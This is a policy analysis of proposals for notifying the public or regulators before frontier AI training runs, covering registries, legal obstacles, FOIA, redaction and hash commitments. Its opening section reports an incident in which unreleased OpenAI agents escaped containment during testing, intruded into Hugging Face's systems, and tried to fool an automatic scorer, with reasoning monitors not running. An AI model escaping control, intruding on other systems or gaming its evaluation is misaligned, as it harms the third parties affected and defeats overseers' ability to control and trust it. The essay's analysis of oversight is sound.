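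The public learned this on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Hugging Face published a full account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published its own, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the models' behaviour. Outsiders learned only then that an OpenAI team had noticed early signs of trouble in late May. Fortune (2026) noted that the prototype still had no public name in September.

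If OpenAI had published a notice of the prototype in the spring, with all eight of Belfield's fields, the dates and the compute almost certainly wouldn't have prevented the attack. Hugging Face remarked that the industry had long forecast attacks by AI agents, so the company already had a general warning. One more model on a public list would not have shown the company which of its systems were weak.

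Public disclosure might have helped a little in finding the culprit. If Hugging Face had known that OpenAI was testing a powerful unreleased model, it might have added AI developers' internal models to its list of suspects and asked sooner. That could have saved a few days at most, but those days had some value because the agents were still working their way through OpenAI's internal network until 19 July.

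The monitoring field is the most promising part of a public notice. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A notice listing which activities OpenAI monitored would have exposed the gap, and an outside expert might have objected. This benefit is speculative, and a list of unmonitored activities would also interest attackers. A regulator could have spotted the same gap from a confidential filing.

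The kind of capability announcement Kokotajlo and Ball want would probably have come too late, because OpenAI's models broke out during the test it was running to find out how capable they were.

Coverage would also have been a problem, because a rule that applied only to models meant for sale would have missed the prototype. A rule based on compute might have caught it, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the trouble grew during reinforcement learning in May and June, and a notice filed before pre-training could have been months old by then. The incident is much better evidence for prompt public reporting of accidents, including the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May, than for notice before training.

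### What the public has done with disclosures

A notice is only worth publishing if somebody uses it, and the record with earlier disclosures is mixed.

In February 2026 a watchdog group compared OpenAI's published safety framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that the company had broken California's new law. OpenAI disputed this by citing ambiguous wording in its own framework, which is an example of the vagueness problem. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The published documents let outsiders make a specific accusation, but there is no public sign that the accusation changed OpenAI's conduct.

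Pressure had more effect after the July attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it on 23 July. AI executives were demanding details, and on 24 July the company promised a public technical report, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, 2026). On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood would conduct an outside assessment. OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to share more once its investigation ended, so pressure does not explain all of the later disclosure, but that first statement had not mentioned an independent study.

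The study was useful because it challenged OpenAI's first account, which was that the models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Still, OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 7 to 13 July, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

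Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI disclosing its own, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other two.

Astra is the best case of a company keeping a published promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development, as its own framework required. OpenAI might have done the same with an unpublished framework, since its models had just broken into another company. Its next statements came close to public notice of a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, revealed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two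 weeks and that its largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, added that the large run had restarted on 28 August. The public had therefore known about a specific run for ten days before it resumed, although OpenAI gave no compute figure, location or end date, and outsiders could not verify the pause.

General measures of openness have had less effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 34% for transparency about training data, 31% for risk reduction and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Low public scores have not made the companies more open for long, and Stanford HAI found them withholding more in 2026. Outsiders have had more success when they could point to an accident or a particular promise, and when someone able to follow it up was already paying attention. So people would probably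 make more use of Tarn's testing schedule than of its compute figure.

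## The case for telling only a regulator

Most people could do little with Tarn's compute figure, but a regulator with the right staff could use it. Suppose Tarn files its whole notice in confidence in February 2027. Officials could look for mismatches between the fields, as Belfield suggests. They would learn that the model might reach Tarn's danger threshold for cyberattacks. They could then reserve government testers for the summer, and ask whether Level 3 security is good enough for the model's weights while Tarn still had time to improve it. The regulator would also hold the notices of Tarn's rivals, so it might be the only body that knew if three companies expected to reach the same threshold in the same quarter.

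Companies would probably also tell a regulator more than they would tell the public. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), developers hold back information because commercial details could reach competitors, news of an accident could damage their reputation, and an admission could be used against them in a lawsuit. No company wants to take these risks alone. A duty to disclose test results might even lead some developers to test less rigorously.

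Confidential filing addresses companies' concerns about competitors and reputation fairly well. It protects them less from lawsuits, because a court can order a company to produce its documents. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. Companies may also fear the regulator itself. If Tarn expects officials to delay its run because of a frank forecast, it will write a vague one for them too. There is little evidence on whether companies are more candid when they report confidentially, since the American reporting rule never took effect. Chinese companies do give their regulator much more than appears on the public list, but they are required to do so.

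Publication also puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. A rival that trains in a country without the rule, or breaks it, could read Tarn's notice without publishing one of its own. People disagree about how much the rival would learn.

### What the main proposals keep closed

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is an author of all four main proposals for confidential reporting. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was the first. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) followed with a longer design. Both describe a government register of the most capable models, similar to existing registers of companies and medical devices. A developer would describe its model to officials in confidence. It would not hand over the weights or training data, or have to meet any safety standard.

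The case for a regulator-only register doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that leading scientists disagree about the danger, and that governments can't settle the matter while they know only what companies choose to tell them. Hadfield's aim is "legibility to the state" rather than public transparency. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see the details of a firm's business because they need them, and nobody concludes that everyone else should see them too. Hadfield doesn't oppose public transparency and accepts that other laws could require it as well.

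Hadfield and colleagues wanted secrecy to protect commercial details so that companies would keep innovating, and contrasted their plan with a draft of the EU's AI Act that included a public database. McKernon and colleagues add safety reasons. The location of the hardware and the names of people with access could help saboteurs and thieves, test results could show criminals how a model might help them, and design details could intensify a race between developers. McKernon and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that a closed registry would be quicker to set up, would meet less resistance from AI companies and would face less public scrutiny, though critics of closed registries would consider reduced scrutiny a drawback.

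Kolt and colleagues sort the information by who needs it. Only the government would receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, compute, data and training methods. Reports of dangerous abilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to selected outside experts and to other developers that filed their own. A rival might therefore learn that Tarn's model can find software flaws, but not how large the run was. They admit that the categories overlap, since a good alignment technique is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. They would also send competitors descriptions of security standards and staff screening, whereas Belfield would keep security details for governments.

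Of these proposals, only Kolt and colleagues' clearly covers runs that have not started. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, and Hadfield's registry applies to developers seeking to deploy a model. Under either rule, Tarn could train its model and use it internally all summer without filing anything. Such a registry could also have missed the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It would need a much earlier deadline to serve as prior notice.

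The registries do have an unusual means of enforcement. Business customers would break the law by using an unregistered model, so they would have to check that a model was registered. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration and quickly cut off the model's market. Customers can check only if some information is public, so McKernon and colleagues would let anyone search for a model and see whether its developer had registered it. Enforcement through customers would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run, because a model in training has no customers.

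Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to a narrower form of disclosure, sharing certain safety information with one another. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples.

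The Forum wants a precise definition of the incidents that must be reported to governments, and would leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. Under that rule, OpenAI might not have had to report the signs of trouble its staff saw in May 2026. Kolt and colleagues would require reports of near misses too. The Forum supports confidential channels in general but takes no position on notice of training runs, including regulator-only notice.

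| Proposal | What developers would file | When | Who would see it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Government | Information that is not a trade secret, as appropriate |
| McKernon and colleagues | Number of weights, compute, data, architecture, hardware, security, test results | Before public deployment, with a check twice a year | Approved officials | Whether a model is on the register |
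| Kolt and colleagues | Current and upcoming runs; risks and incidents; safeguards | Left open | Government for runs; also developers and experts for risks and safeguards | Nothing specified |
| Hadfield | Compute, quantity and sources of data, number of weights, tests, known risks | When seeking to deploy | Government | Registration status, at least for buyers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Precisely defined incidents | After an incident, with time for analysis | A designated authority | Nothing specified |

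### Compelled speech

In the United States, companies can challenge public disclosure requirements under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under "strict scrutiny", the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which states rarely can. Commercial speech usually gets "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

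The Supreme Court set an easier test for some compelled disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require the ad to mention those costs. Under the test, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

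The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the clinics would probably win their challenge. It reasoned that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion is a controversial subject.

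*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to technology regulation. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general on how they defined and policed content such as hate speech and misinformation, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports would force companies to give opinions on contested matters. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that this part of the law probably failed.

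The leading AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data once the public can use a model. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets and the number of data points. xAI argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *xAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

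On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help consumers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) noted. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

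Requiring public notice of Tarn's run would be harder to defend in court than AB 2013's requirement to publish a data summary. Consumers can use a data summary to compare products on sale. In February 2027 Tarn would have no product to compare, so a court might decide the notice was not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny.

A state could reply that investors need the information, an argument that partly worked for California's climate laws. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report their own greenhouse emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges regarded the emissions figures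 as facts about a company's past operations, while the risk reports called for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

By that reasoning, the expected-capability field is the most vulnerable part of a public notice, because Tarn would have to predict whether its model will be dangerous, and people disagree sharply about AI risk. The dates and compute look more like plain facts, though before training they are still plans. The climate ruling is preliminary and concerns a different industry, so it is only a guide.

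Regulator-only notice avoids most of these problems because Tarn would say nothing to the public. Bernal, following a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices, distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from laws that make it report to the government. Laws of the first kind generally called for strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial. A company could still cite *X Corp.*, where the reports also went to an official first, but the official in that case had to publish them. A court would probably treat a factual, confidential filing more like a tax return.

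### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a planned training run is a trade secret, a law that forces Tarn to publish it may be a taking.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency disclosed data filed in those years. After 1978 companies knew when they filed what the agency could disclose, so Monsanto had no claim for data it filed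 on those terms.

*Monsanto* therefore helps opponents of public notice less than it first appears to. A legislature could announce that notices will be public, and Tarn would know the terms before it trained anything. Tarn's best answer is that Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, whereas Tarn needs no permission to train a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the tobacco companies knew what the law required.

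xAI made a similar claim about its datasets and has so far failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had not explained what was distinctive about its own. Its competitors' behaviour did not help. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. Tarn could be much more specific about a start date and a FLOP total, though it would still have to show that rivals could profit from them.

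The precedent is strongest when a government has promised secrecy. If a regulator took Tarn's notice in confidence and a later government published it, Tarn would be in much the same position as Monsanto was with its data from the 1970s. Lawmakers who begin with regulator-only notice may find it expensive to publish the old notices later.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Tarn's notice would be such a record. The most relevant exemption, the fourth, covers trade secrets and any commercial or financial information obtained from a person that is privileged or confidential.

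For decades, courts generally held that information companies were required to file was "confidential" only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, but a regulator could give one, so the ruling makes confidential filing much safer.

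This protection still has some gaps. Since 2016 an agency that withholds a record has also had to foresee harm from releasing it, and the agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release would hurt a business. The exemption also protects only what the company keeps private. If Tarn's chief executive mentions the Nebraska cluster in an interview, the agency would have trouble treating that information as confidential.

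The table shows how these rules would apply to Tarn's notice if the regulator promised confidentiality and Tarn is large enough that California requires it to publish a safety framework. The entries are estimates because no court has ruled on a notice like this.

| Field | If someone asks in March 2027 | If someone asks after the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Withhold | Release any dates that Tarn has announced |
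| Compute | Withhold | Withhold, unless Tarn has published the total |
| Data | Withhold | Release the broad description, which AB 2013 makes public anyway; the exact number of tokens could stay closed |
| Expected capability | Probably withhold, though a requester could argue that a forecast of danger is not commercial | Uncertain; the forecast may embarrass Tarn more than it helps rivals |
| Monitoring | Release what Tarn's published framework already says; withhold the test schedule | Much the same, with a weaker case for the schedule |
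| Location | Release the site if building permits identify it; withhold its link to this run | Release whatever Tarn has said about the site |
| Security | Withhold the details | Withhold the details |
| Evaluators | Uncertain, especially for the government institute, whose role is partly the government's own information | Release the names that appear in Tarn's report |

The exemption would therefore protect most of the notice during training, when secrecy matters most to Tarn, and less of it afterwards. Officials who release the notice piece by piece could also reveal more than they intend, since anyone with both the dates and the cluster's speed can estimate the compute.

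An agency can reveal a training run even by refusing to release the notice of it. If the agency replied that it held a notice from Tarn but would not release it, the requester would know that Tarn had a large run under way or planned. Agencies can sometimes avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists, but it would be simpler to have every large developer file each quarter, whether or not it plans a run.

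Congress could close most of these gaps by writing confidentiality into the law that requires companies to report. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that certain other statutes require them to keep secret. The Defense Production Act would have protected reports under Biden's order this way, and a special rule does the same for export licence applications. An agency's promise of confidentiality is weaker because officials and courts have to apply the general exemption to each field of a report.

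### Whether anyone would act on the notices

Regulator-only disclosure works only if the regulator is competent and independent, and critics doubt that it would be either. Officials who deal mainly with a handful of AI companies may come to see things as the companies do, or hope to work for them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't point to warnings that the regulator ignored. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief in support of AB 2013, objects to large technology companies' control over information about their systems and says that users need that information as consumers and as citizens. If companies report only to a regulator, they still largely control what the public learns.

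The proposals differ on how to keep the regulator independent. McKernon and colleagues would have the government run the registry with as little outsourcing as possible. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft as warnings about private oversight. Hadfield would rely more on private firms. Government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license competing firms to turn those outcomes into technical rules and supervise compliance. But each AI company would choose its own supervisor, which gives the supervising firms an obvious reason to be lenient, and the government would need enough expertise to notice. Kolt and colleagues would bring in outside experts but would not show them the notices of training runs.

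Lack of staff is a serious objection, though the number of notices would be small. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its rule to cover at most fifteen companies, which would mean about sixty short notifications a year, plus the answers to its questions. A small team could read all of that. It would be harder to hire people who could tell whether Tarn's forecast was plausible, and to give them the power to act if it wasn't. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about incidents, that a government that can receive reports cannot necessarily respond to them. Hadfield answers that officials would gain expertise by running the registry, which is plausible over several years but would not help much with a run that starts in March.

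Supporters of regulator-only notice struggle most to show outsiders that officials read the files. The search page that McKernon and colleagues propose would confirm that Tarn had registered its model, but not that anyone had studied the entry. A regulator could publish yearly totals of notices, questions and inspections without exposing individual companies. These totals would show if the office did nothing, but not whether its questions were good or merely routine. Someone outside the agency, such as a legislative auditor, would have to judge that by reading a sample of the notices alongside the regulator's replies, and would need the right to report publicly on how well the regulator had done its job.

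## The case for telling the regulator everything and the public a part

Divided notice, which gives the regulator everything and the public a part, is meant to keep the benefits of a confidential filing while giving outsiders enough information to ask what officials did with the filing. The companies that made the Seoul promises in 2024 have already accepted this principle. Commitment VII, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promises openness "except insofar as" publication would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the benefit to society could not justify. Companies should still share whatever they withhold on these grounds with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

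Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* took the exception to mean that a company need not provide any information if its disclosure would do such harm. But "except insofar as" suggests that the company may withhold only the part that does the harm. If Tarn's street address would help saboteurs, Tarn can leave it out and still name the state.

Commitment VII covers how a company carries out its safety promises and doesn't mention start dates or FLOP totals. A company could therefore meet the commitment without announcing any particular run. Belfield goes further and applies the same test to every field of a notice filed before training.

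### Belfield's test, field by field

| Field | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold | Belfield's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Public services can prepare | Rivals could infer release dates and costs, and change their own plans to compete | Undecided |
| Compute | Outsiders can better predict capability, energy use and emissions | Reveals costs and likely performance | Undecided |
| Data | Informs debate about capabilities, risks and copyright | Rivals may not know that a valuable dataset exists | Undecided |
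| Expected capability | Makes companies more predictable and accountable | Reveals likely performance and costs | Undecided |
| Monitoring | Reassures people that the company is watching for surprises | Could expose weak points to hackers | Publish, with care over the detail |
| Location | Shows who is responsible for the cluster and how it gets its power | Reveals costs; could attract attacks | Undecided on the commercial side; details that raise risk go only to trusted bodies |
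| Security | Spreads good practice | Shows attackers where to look | Publish only that security is good enough to meet the company's commitments |
| Evaluators | Lets people check that testing is independent and well resourced | Might slightly raise the evaluators' own risk of attack | Mostly publish |

The test settles the fields at the two ends of the scale. Tarn would name its evaluators and the six weeks they will have, and would say publicly only that its security is adequate. The regulator would learn that "adequate" means Level 3 on RAND's scale. (Belfield notes that some companies already publish their level, and would let them continue if it adds no risk.)

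For the five undecided fields, Belfield says that the benefits and drawbacks must be weighed and that companies, researchers and civil society should all have a say in what is commercially sensitive. This is reasonable but leaves most of the dispute open. On the evidence so far, the case for publication is weakest for the compute figure, because a regulator could use it but few members of the public could.

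Belfield's argument about location is also weaker for smaller clusters. Belfield argues that secrecy will matter less as clusters grow, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training and anyone can see its power supply in satellite images. Tarn's 100,000 chips would draw roughly 0.15 gigawatts. A site of that size could just as well be serving customers, so its location would not by itself reveal a training run.

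### Publishing some fields, or rough ones

The simplest division is to publish some fields and give the rest only to the regulator, much as American notices of large arms sales can have a public text and a classified annex. A lawmaker who does this has to check what readers could infer about the withheld fields from the published ones.

Suppose Tarn publishes its training dates but discloses compute and location only to the regulator. A journalist finds the Nebraska site through building permits and estimates that it holds 100,000 chips. The published dates show a 90-day run, so at 20% to 50% utilisation the total must be between 1.6 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If Tarn had said only that the run would start in the first half of 2027, the journalist would also have to guess its length. A guess of 60 to 150 days gives a range of 1.0 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator therefore has to make the published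 dates less precise to protect the compute figure.

Tarn could also blur its compute figure by reporting a band, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP". At the prices assumed earlier for Tarn's run, that covers anything from about $140 million to $1.4 billion of computation, which would be little help to a rival estimating Tarn's budget. The public would still learn that the run is above the legal threshold, but most people in the industry would have guessed that about any company training a frontier model. A wide band therefore protects Tarn partly because readers learn very little from it.

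Bands can also reveal a run's approximate size when a company has to correct its entry. If a company planned a run of 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP and further training added a fifth to that, the total would pass 10^27 and the company would have to move its entry to the next band. Rivals would then know that the run was close to 10^27, which is much more precise than either band. The regulator could prevent this by accepting the correction in confidence and updating the public entry only on a fixed date.

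### Publishing later

The regulator could instead hold the full notice and publish it after a delay, as the American trial registry does for medical devices that regulators have not yet approved. Tarn would file in February 2027 and the notice would appear when the model came out in September. Critics could then compare the six weeks of testing that Tarn promised with the testing it did. By then the dates would have lost most of their commercial value.

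Delayed publication doesn't help a school or a software company that wanted time to prepare. It also needs a deadline that doesn't depend on release, because a company may never release a model. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. A rule could require publication at release or a year after training starts, whichever comes first. But one date won't suit every field in the disclosure. Tarn's start date is stale by September, but a description of its data may still help a rival, and the building's address may be sensitive for as long as the building stands.

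The strongest reason to publish late is that it lets the public scrutinize the regulator as well as the company. If the notice came out with the regulator's questions and Tarn's answers, outsiders could see whether anyone had followed up the warning about cyberattacks. Officials who know in February that outsiders will later be able to check this have a reason to read the file properly.

Regulators could publish some of their questions sooner. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, disclosed that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about recent loss-of-control incidents. It listed the subjects of the questions, which included every case of a model breaching containment and whether the EU was affected. The public learned what the regulator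 was asking about without seeing the companies' answers.

### Leaving out the name

An agency could publish the facts without naming the company, as Kokotajlo and Ball suggested for new capabilities. In February 2027 the agency might report on its website that a company will start a run above 10^26 FLOP within six months and thinks the model may reach a danger threshold for cyberattacks. This would warn hospitals and banks without drawing publicity to Tarn.

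Suppose Tarn and four fictional rivals, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dune, are the only companies training at this scale. Alder knows the notice isn't about itself. It can also rule out Birch, which released a model last month, and Cedar, which has said its next run must wait for a new data centre. That leaves Tarn and Dune, and a little gossip from chip suppliers could tell Alder which of them it is. A member of the public who knows none of this may suspect all five. Anonymity would therefore hide Tarn better from the people who want to hold it to its promises than from its competitors.

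### Industry totals

A regulator could also add up the companies' figures and publish only the total. This works well when there are many contributors, because no reader knows enough of the other figures to subtract them, but it works badly with only five. Suppose the regulator announces that the five companies plan runs totalling 16.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the first half of 2027, and an analyst at Alder wants to know Tarn's share.

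| Company | Planned compute (× 10^26 FLOP) | What Alder's analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5.2 | The exact figure |
| Birch | 4.4 | The figure, which Birch has told investors |
| Cedar | 2.3 | The figure, which Cedar has mentioned in a blog post |
| Dune | 1.6 | An estimate of 1.3 to 1.9, from the size of Dune's data centre |
| Tarn | 3.1 | Nothing |
| Total | 16.6 | The published total |

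Subtracting the three known figures leaves 4.7 for Dune and Tarn together. Subtracting the estimate for Dune leaves between 2.8 and 3.4 for Tarn, which is within 10% of the true figure. The analyst has a better figure than the journalist who found Tarn's building and knew the exact dates. If Tarn were the only company starting a run in that period, the total would be Tarn's figure.

Rounding the total would make Tarn's figure harder to work out. If the regulator rounded to the nearest 5 × 10^26, it would announce 15 × 10^26, and the same subtraction would put Tarn anywhere from the legal threshold of 1.0 × 10^26 up to 4.3 × 10^26. Voters debating AI policy could manage with the rounded figure, especially if it were published every year and showed a trend, but nobody could use it to prepare for a particular model or check a particular promise.

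California's yearly incident totals will have the same problem, although the state must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. If the report counts one incident in a year when newspapers covered one, readers will be able to identify the company even without its name.

### Europe's combined forecasts

The European Union plans to combine companies' forecasts of what their models will be able to do. The plan builds on the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory divides the most serious risks into tiers, for example by how much a model could help with a cyberattack. It must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models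 has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. A sample framework from METR (2025) includes such estimates.

These forecasts can reach the regulator before training. Under the code, a company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that. If Tarn signed the code and gave notice on 18 December 2026, the AI Office would have the framework by 22 January 2027, more than five weeks before the run. The framework covers all of Tarn's models and would not have to mention the March run, but it would contain Tarn's forecast of when the company will cross the next tier, which would fill part of the gap left by the EU's notice.

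The code also allows a company to draw on aggregate forecasts made with other companies. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets the companies that signed the code, considered combining their forecasts. Doing this through a government body would reduce the legal risk. Belfield points out that competition law is a much greater concern when a select group of rivals exchange sensitive information privately than when they give it to a government or publish it.

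There is no public sign of a combined forecast yet. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's meeting of 17 July, which dealt with monitoring models after release, companies that relax their safety rules because rivals have done so, and web crawlers. The meeting ended with an update on "ongoing initiatives", which may have included the forecasts. The European Commission didn't mention the forecasts in November when it listed the first subjects for its scientific panel. This is only weak evidence that the plan has stalled, because the AI Office could be collecting forecasts without announcing it.

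The choice of statistic would matter as much as the decision to publish. Suppose the five companies expect to cross the next cyber tier in June 2027 (Alder), September 2027 (Tarn), December 2027 (Birch), March 2028 (Cedar) and September 2028 (Dune). Publishing the median, December 2027, would reveal little, because Tarn, for example, would learn only that it is earlier than the middle of the group. But hospitals and banks need to be ready by the earliest date, June 2027, and would be six months late if they relied on the median. Publishing the earliest date would warn them in time, but every company would also learn that one of the five expects to cross the tier then.

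### Redaction with reasons

Under SB 53, a company may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

The rule applies to safety frameworks and to reports on released models, but a lawmaker could extend it to notices of training runs. Tarn's public notice might then include the line "Location: name of the site and number of chips removed to protect cybersecurity". Readers would know that Tarn had supplied the information and could dispute the reason for removing it. An investigator could later compare the public and regulator's versions. Neither check would be possible if Tarn left the details out without saying so.

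SB 53's weak point is that the company makes the redactions and keeps the only full copy. The law doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether a redaction was necessary, so a company could call anything embarrassing a trade secret. Europe's code (Samwald et al.) is stronger on disclosure to the regulator but weaker on disclosure to the public. Signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions to the model reports. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards, and they don't have to say what they removed. A combined rule would give the regulator the full text and require the company to explain each redaction to the public.

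Some companies would object to the full filing. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, points out that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, while developers often work with other firms' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements. A company could have to choose between its contract and its duty to the state. The risk to trade secrets seems modest, since California exempts the confidential filings from its public records law and lets only staff who need the summaries of internal risk see them. Whether a filing would breach a non-disclosure agreement depends on the agreement's wording, but many already allow disclosures that the law requires.

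### Fixing the text with a hash

With each of these methods, the public must trust that the notice it eventually sees is the one the company wrote before training. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two files that produce the same string.

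Tarn would proceed as follows.

1. It writes its full notice, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It computes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), the hash of the random number and the notice together.
3. In February 2027 it publishes *c*, and gives *m* and *r* to the regulator, which checks that they produce *c*.
4. After the model's release, it publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the string from February.

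The random number keeps a rival from guessing what the notice says. Suppose notices follow a standard form and the rival thinks there are 180 possible start dates, 180 possible compute figures and 20 possible sites, which makes 648,000 combinations. If Tarn had hashed the form alone, a laptop could try every combination in about a second and find the one whose hash matched. A 256-bit random number has more than 10^77 possible values, which is far too many to try.

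Tarn could also make a separate commitment for each field, each with its own random number. It could then reveal the testing plan in September and keep the location secret for years, and readers could still verify the plan. A commitment meant to last that long depends on the hash function remaining secure, so Tarn might publish strings from two different hash functions.

When the strings match, readers know that Tarn had settled on this exact text by February, but not that the text was true. Tarn could commit to a false compute figure and later reveal the same figure, and the check would succeed. SB 53 gives some protection because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A commitment would help an investigator prove what the company wrote and when.

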